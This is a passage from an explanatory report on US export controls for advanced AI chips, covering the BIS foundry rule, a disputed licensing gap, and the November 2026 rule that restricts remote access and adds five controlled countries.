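- **An approved packaging company does the work** and makes the same attestation. BIS listed 24 of these companies.

For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The estimate multiplies each die's area by the most transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, so a customer cannot lower the count by saying that its design leaves space empty. The two-die package in the example above counts as 60 billion transistors and fails the test.

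Chinese designers cannot become approved or authorized. Under the original rule, they could still have smaller chips made, such as a modest processor at TSMC, if an approved company did the packaging, and CSIS advised them to do so. They could not get a large AI chip made this way.

BIS meant the authorized category to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would have to apply for approval, and would lose its authorized status 180 days after applying. A week before that date, BIS postponed it to 31 December 2026 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). BIS wanted to give designers more time to apply and itself more time to process applications, and it estimated that the extension would lead to 20 more approved designers.

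The extension also gave any front company in an eligible place another eight months without government vetting. Such a company would still have to pass the foundry's customer questionnaire, which covers, for example, whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. But a foundry has fewer ways to find a hidden owner than the US government does.

### The missing license requirement

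Khan, who worked on both of the January 2025 rules, argued to Hawkins that the foundry rule had lost its "legal hook." That argument depends on the difference between classifying a chip and requiring a license for it. The presumption puts a chip in category 3A090.a. Whether a chip in that category needs a license depends on its destination and buyer, and only the worldwide requirement in section 742.6 covered every foreign destination.

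Suppose a chip designer in Singapore that has no visible Chinese parent, and is neither approved nor authorized, orders the 60-billion-transistor product from TSMC. TSMC has to presume that the product is a 3A090.a item. If BIS enforces the worldwide requirement, TSMC needs a license to ship it to Singapore. If BIS does not enforce it, TSMC could comply fully with the presumption and still ship without a license, because the remaining older controls cover neither Singapore nor buyers without a Chinese parent.

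A front company outside China would have gained the most from the argument. It would not have helped Sophgo repeat its order openly, because deliveries to China needed a license under controls that everyone agreed were still in force, and the presumption would have made it much harder to pass the dies off as uncontrolled.

People familiar with the administration's discussions gave Hawkins a different hypothetical, in which TSMC or Samsung legally makes advanced chips for Tencent. BIS's guidance has covered that case since 31 May 2026, because Tencent is headquartered in China. The guidance does not cover a designer whose Chinese owner is unknown to the foundry.

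BIS denies that this loophole ever existed. A BIS official told Hawkins that the agency had not rescinded any part of the foundry rule and was considering further guidance on it.

The official text offers some support for that position. In its introduction to the foundry rule, BIS wrote that the rule itself "imposes a broader license requirement" on foundries and packaging companies, for any destination. If the requirement comes from the foundry rule itself, the announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule did not affect it. BIS also extended the deadline for authorized designers in April 2026, almost a year after that announcement, citing section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). It would have had little reason to keep adjusting a rule it thought had no effect.

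But the same introduction refers readers to section 742.6 for the license requirement and says that section "works in conjunction with" the presumption. When both rules were new, the CSIS analysis by Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas similarly described the foundry rule as a supplement to the AI Diffusion Rule. The May 31 guidance made BIS's position harder to defend because BIS kept its non-enforcement policy for buyers with no Chinese parent and made no exception for foundries. Read literally, that policy covers TSMC's sale to the designer in Singapore.

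As with the servers, the regulation required a license throughout the gap period, and the dispute is over whether BIS had waived that requirement. BIS almost certainly did not intend to waive it for foundries. But a foundry could make a better argument from BIS's published statements than a server maker could, because the server maker knew after 31 May 2026 what BIS wanted.

### Moolenaar's two proposals

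More than two months after the guidance, BIS had not clarified the point. In his August letter, Moolenaar warned that because the AI Diffusion Rule was no longer enforced, foundries could conclude that the foundry rule wasn't either. He thought this would greatly increase the risk of another case like Sophgo's.

He suggested that BIS could issue a second document like the May 31 guidance, confirming that the worldwide license requirement still applied to exports by foundries. He did not regard this as a new restriction, because "many in the semiconductor industry already appear to have adopted this interpretation." The document was meant to stop other companies from adopting the looser interpretation.

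His more thorough alternative was for BIS to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and, in the same regulation, add a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries and packaging companies to section 744.23. The foundry rule would then no longer depend on a provision that BIS had disowned.

The press release that accompanied the letter did not help the case for the strict reading. In it, Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China wrote that the Biden administration had "rolled" the checks on foundries' customers into the AI Diffusion Rule. But BIS had published the checks as a separate rule, which is the main reason to think they survived.

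### Did the November 2026 rule close the gap?

BIS chose a regulation rather than more guidance, but it did not adopt Moolenaar's second proposal in full. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), the official text of the November 2026 rule, replaced the worldwide license requirement with requirements for the countries that the older controls had covered, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

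It also made the presumption harder to overcome for designers in those places. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, gives the most detailed account. If a designer is located in one of the five countries or in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or has its ultimate parent there, it now needs approved or authorized status, and an attestation from a foundry or an approved packaging company no longer counts.

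The change targets Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip's transistor count below the limit and have the chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. It also affects ordinary businesses. 이 reports that small designers without approved status were the main users of the attestations. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, and they could lose orders. A start-up in Singapore that designs a camera processor now has to get BIS's approval, or its foundry has to get a license, even if the chip is far too weak to train an AI model.

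According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the part of the AI Diffusion Rule that applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination. Without it, a die that TSMC made in Taiwan for an independent company in another country might not have been subject to US rules. BIS also kept a license exception for manufacturing, so a company like Nvidia can still send its dies to Malaysia for packaging.

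However, a chip can be subject to US rules without needing a license. The table compares the license requirements before and after the rule took effect on 19 November. It assumes that the foundry ships an advanced chip to the designer's own country and has not overcome the presumption.

| Designer | License needed in June 2026, according to BIS? | License needed in June 2026, on Khan's argument? | License needed now? |
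|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Shanghai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore company with no Chinese parent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Philippine company with no Chinese parent | Yes | No | Probably not |

The third row shows the case that worried Moolenaar, which the new rule resolves. Singapore is now a controlled destination in its own right, so there is a license requirement to which the presumption can apply. A front company there can no longer get around the controls just by hiding its owner.

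The last row shows a remaining weakness. The Philippines is not in Country Group D or among the five added countries. Because the worldwide requirement is gone, a foundry that presumes a chip is controlled would apparently need no license to send it there unless the designer had a Chinese parent. BIS has therefore made the gap Khan described, previously a matter of interpretation, part of the rule for the Philippines.

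If front companies move, BIS can add countries to the list. It can also impose a license requirement on a foundry by letter, even for goods made abroad, a power the 2025 foundry rule confirmed. To comply with the November rule's restrictions on remote access, foundries must also investigate whether people or companies in China directly or indirectly own or control their customers. The gap is much narrower than it was, but BIS has not closed it for every country.

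The new rule may also make it harder to punish past sales, because BIS wrote in it that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." A foundry accused of shipping without a license during the gap period could quote that statement in its defense.

### Is there evidence that anyone used it?

No public evidence shows that a foundry used this gap to make advanced chips for a Chinese company. The Sophgo orders predate the foundry rule, and Hawkins's sources offered Tencent only as a hypothetical example. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. He was arguing for stricter enforcement, so he had good reason to mention any violation he knew of.

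He also asked BIS to brief his staff by 31 August on whether it had found any chips diverted because a foundry ignored the rule. BIS does not appear to have published an answer.

Foundries had less reason to take the risk than the companies that assemble servers. Only a few can make chips this advanced, so BIS can watch them closely. TSMC was also already facing a large penalty over Sophgo. Most of the foundries' revenue from advanced chips comes from designers in the United States, Taiwan and allied countries, who could use the approved or authorized route. A foundry would have been risking that business for a comparatively small order from an unknown company in Singapore.

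A front company could still have deceived a careful foundry, as Sophgo did. If the company had obtained authorized status under false pretenses, for example, it would not have needed the gap. Such fraud might also stay hidden for some time. TSMC's work for Huawei became public only after TechInsights opened the finished processors, and by then Huawei had millions of the dies.

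## What did the November 2026 rule change?

The May 31 guidance confirmed one license requirement and changed nothing else. BIS still declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule against other buyers, and Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed both. It removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, added license requirements for five countries, restricted the use of chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies, and tightened the checks that foundries must make.

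BIS issued the 132-page document as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies and governments have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and BIS could still revise the details.

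### Country controls replace the worldwide requirement

Until November, the EAR required a license to send the most powerful chips to any foreign country, but BIS enforced this only for some countries and for buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The new rule brings the text closer to what BIS enforced. It restores the older requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster explains, and drops the worldwide one. An independent company in Poland that buys B200s no longer has to rely on BIS not enforcing the worldwide requirement.

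BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the five-country requirement. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep adding AI chips to a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one.

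This requirement depends on where the chips are going, so it applies even when a buyer hides its owner. A distributor that sells B200s to a Malaysian company now needs a license even if the company's ownership papers are forged. The Jakarta company that supplied computing power to INF Tech had no Chinese parent, but a seller would need a license to ship it the same racks today.

### Where is the headquarters test now?

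The headquarters test remains, but its place in the regulations now matters less for Malaysia and more for countries outside the new list. In the rule's introduction, BIS wrote that "at present" a license is required to supply advanced chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau. That passage does not cite a section of the EAR.

Since May, BIS had based the test for ".a" items on the worldwide requirement in section 742.6, which the new rule removes. Undoing the AI Diffusion Rule's edits would most naturally put those items back in section 744.23(a)(3)(i), where BIS listed all the controlled chips in the 2023 version, including the ones it later moved.

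If the test is back in section 744.23, its knowledge condition is probably back too. A seller in Tokyo that ships B200s to a well-disguised Chinese subsidiary in Japan would have a defense that it arguably lacked in June. A seller shipping to Malaysia would not have that defense, because Malaysia is now a controlled destination.

The exemption for American buyers also depends on the test remaining in force. RiCloud AI has its headquarters in California and its parent company in Shenzhen. If it wanted to install B200s in Malaysia, it could point out that it is "headquartered in" the United States, but the seller would still need a license because of the parent company.

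### How BIS reached rented chips

BIS had long treated renting computing power as outside its rules. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The Biden administration tried to get around this by controlling the models that customers trained. Its AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models, and BIS presumed that some cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an unauthorized export of those weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concludes that the loophole reopened when the Trump administration abandoned the rule.

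In November BIS applied the restriction to the chips instead. New section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The data center can be in any foreign country. The restriction mainly affects data centers outside the embargoed countries, since chips bound for China already needed a license, although Johnson describes it as covering data centers in those countries.

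AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says the rule treats remote access as an export. That is a fair description of the rule's effect but not of its legal method. When a developer in Shenzhen uses a server in Johor, for example, the rule restricts sending chips to that data center or switching them to that use. It does not treat the developer's login as an export. Wiley therefore reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without abandoning it.

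The rule appears not to cover data centers inside the United States. A delivery there is not an export, so under section 744.24 BIS has no transaction to license when an operator in Texas rents a server to a Chinese company.

Section 744.24 also covers the less powerful ".b" chips. It overrides the EAR's "de minimis" provisions, which usually exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the section by building a few American chips into a large foreign computer system if it knows the system is for a prohibited use.

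### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. A data center can therefore provide about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 TPP per chip) or about 333 B200s (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000) to Chinese companies before the restriction applies.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Most complete servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 eight-chip servers |
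| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 eight-chip servers |
| Blackwell chip in the GB200 NVL72 rack | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks of 72 chips |
| Rubin (preliminary figures) | 140,000 | 85 | 10 eight-chip servers |

The best-documented rentals were far above the threshold. The Jakarta racks that INF Tech used come to nearly eight times the threshold, and the 36,000 Blackwell chips reportedly meant for ByteDance in Malaysia come to more than 100 times.

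The threshold would slow a serious developer more than stop one. Unemployment Labs estimated that each Chinese model it examined took 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. At the low end, a developer could do the same work on 333 B200s in about three months. At the high end, the work would take more than two years, assuming it divides perfectly, and the model would be obsolete by then.

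A company could also try to rent 300 B200s in each of ten places. BIS partly guarded against this by counting together the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings in Johor that each provide 200 B200s to a Chinese developer stay within the limit if they operate separately, but exceed it if they run as one system, because they then provide 400 chips. Ten unrelated providers in ten countries would be hard to count as linked, though a developer would also find it hard to train one large model across them.

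How to count several customers is less clear. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 B200s in the same data center. None exceeds the threshold alone, but together they use almost twice the permitted amount. BIS's introduction refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. An operator that wants to be safe would add up their chips. It might also separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which Morrison Foerster suggests considering.

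### What the seller and the data center have to know

To be liable, a seller must have "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. A server maker could hardly deny having it if it supplied a new hosting company whose only signed tenant was a Shanghai AI lab. BIS also expects sellers and data centers, like foundries, to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

Responsibility for getting a license can later pass to the data center operator. If a Malaysian operator buys 1,000 B200s for local banks and a year later offers 500 of them to a company in Beijing, the operator must get the license because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. This applies even if the operator was not a party to the original export.

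BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that pick products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed, because it does not think they pose the same security threat. ByteDance could rent a large number of chips to select videos for TikTok, but not to train a language model. The same servers can do both, so a data center that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

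### Can the Malaysian subsidiary still buy or rent?

The Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia now faces license requirements whether it buys or rents chips. The table applies the new rule to five ways it might get access to B200s.

| What the subsidiary does | License because the chips go to Malaysia? | License because of the headquarters test? | License because of section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
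| Buys 400 B200s for its own data center | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rents 400 B200s that a seller is about to ship to an independent Malaysian company | Yes | Normally no | Yes |
| Rents 400 B200s that the Malaysian company already has | No new shipment | Normally no | Yes |
| Rents 400 B200s in an American company's Malaysian data center | No, if the reports are filed | Normally no | Yes |
| Rents 300 B200s that a seller is about to ship to an independent Malaysian company | Yes | Normally no | No |

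The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications for renting under section 744.24 case by case, but its January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Renting therefore remains the more promising route, though it is now subject to licensing, and BIS can attach conditions or refuse.

### Services that were already running

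Data centers that already provided more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Sellers have until 21 December to complete qualifying shipments that were on their way on 19 November.

BIS wrote in its introduction that an operator who misses the February deadline must get a license or "face future export restrictions". It did not say there that missing the deadline is a violation. This wording may reflect a legal difficulty. An operator that keeps serving an old customer does not export anything or change how it uses its chips, so BIS has no obvious transaction to prohibit. BIS can still refuse the operator new chips, which is a serious threat to a company that must replace its servers every few years.

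The deadline also affects chips that BIS (2026) let operators keep using under the May 31 guidance. Suppose a subsidiary with a Chinese parent bought Blackwell servers in late 2025. If it has up to 41 eight-chip B200 servers, it is within the threshold and needs only the May relief. A 42nd server would put it over the threshold, and it would apparently have to apply by February, because its own use counts as providing significant computing power to a company with a Chinese parent.

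A subsidiary that applies would tell BIS what chips it has and who uses them. If BIS's view of the gap period is right, the subsidiary might be describing an illegal sale. But the subsidiary risks losing access to American chips if it does not apply.

### Were earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster writes that, in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before November. If those deployments already needed a license, most of the industry was wrong to think that renting out access without one was lawful.

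An argument for that position could rest on the word "for". Since 2023, the headquarters test has applied to chips sent to other countries "for an entity that is headquartered in" China. A Jakarta company that buys 32 racks to serve one Shanghai tenant has, in an ordinary sense, bought them for that tenant. On this reading, the seller needed a license all along if it knew about the arrangement. BIS also calls the new restriction "a logical extension of existing controls".

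Most of the evidence suggests that the old section did not cover these data centers. The example in the 2023 text was a cloud provider headquartered in China, not an independent provider with a Chinese customer. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 encouraged companies to treat rental as unregulated, and Wiley states that US export controls did not bar such remote access before the new rule. Export lawyers told the Wall Street Journal the same about the INF Tech arrangement. BIS would also have had little need for a new section if the old one were enough.

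The broad reading is most plausible for a data center built and equipped for one Chinese company, especially if that company chose the chips or paid for them in advance. It is weak for an ordinary cloud provider that bought servers for many customers and later rented some to a Chinese one. Either way, a company that relied on the published opinions could object that BIS had not given it fair notice.

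### The case for the rule

In its press release, BIS (2026) justified the rule mainly as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. As long as a developer in Shenzhen could rent servers that its own subsidiary could not buy, the restriction on buying did little to limit its computing power.

BIS also wrote that advanced models trained on such chips could support weapons development, cyber espionage and disinformation. There is little evidence that Chinese military units have used rented chips abroad, so BIS was describing a possible risk. The argument better supports identifying the customers, because the old system did not require anyone to tell the government about a Chinese customer renting chips in Malaysia.

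In his committee's press release, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" and said it would help protect America's lead in AI.

### Objections

BIS has to enforce the rule with a staff that Kessler said in July had more cases than it could handle. Evidence of a rental is usually in a foreign company's files, and a Chinese developer can rent through a Singapore reseller. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises enforcement capacity as an issue, along with the choice of countries and the cost of compliance.

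BIS partly addresses the enforcement problem by putting pressure on other governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats could persuade Malaysia to inspect its data centers, but they could also strain relations with countries whose customs officers the United States needs for enforcement.

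Including Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand is easy to defend, because investigators and journalists have described smuggling, suspect companies or large rentals to Chinese customers there. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain from the public evidence. India is not among the five countries, although C4ADS traced restricted chips through India to Hong Kong and mainland China.

The rule also burdens some companies more than others. A Japanese cloud company needs a license to expand in Singapore, while an American rival doesn't. The Trump administration had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule partly because it gave friendly countries second-tier status. The new rule treats five of those countries in much the same way, though it doesn't extend that treatment to the rest of the world.

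The way the government wrote the rule also drew criticism. According to BIS's press release, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS must still interpret the rule, process the applications and bring the cases.

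China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). But Beijing had been slow to let companies buy licensed H200s, to protect its own chip industry. A rule that makes American chips harder to rent also pushes Chinese companies toward domestic ones.

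### Effects on Chinese AI companies

Moonshot AI may be among the companies most exposed to the rule. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access to Nvidia chips. The rule does not cut off that access entirely, because Moonshot can still rent below the threshold and its providers can apply for licenses.

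SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about five times the reported cost of ByteDance's project in Malaysia. The total includes both cancelled deals and deals that may go ahead once BIS grants a license, and it dates from the first weeks after the rule, when companies had the most reason to wait.

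Nvidia had also begun to restrict rentals before BIS acted. A week before the government released the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had told overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. Nvidia's quota may therefore account for some of the lost business. But BIS's limit is much tighter for large sites. Under a 51 percent quota, a data center with 10,000 B200s could have rented 4,900 to Chinese customers, almost 15 times the new threshold.

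SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep running finished models abroad. This fits the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Training a large model requires many closely connected chips, which together soon exceed it, but a company can answer users' questions from many small, separate sites.

Developers that train in China will need chips there. SemiAnalysis estimates in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips, well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled through 2025. The new rule does not address chips already in China, and it could raise the price smugglers get for more. Downing reported black-market prices of $2.8 million for a B300 rack even before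 the rule took effect.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could give the restrictions a firmer basis than an interim rule. Nanos and colleagues list two upcoming bills. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would write remote access into the export control statute. BIS could then regulate rented computing power directly, rather than through the shipment or use of a chip, and a later administration could not remove that authority by changing a regulation. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment like those of the United States.

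Lawmakers were also considering adding stricter chip controls to the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. They had not decided by 3 December 2026, when The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* that they were seeking the president's support.
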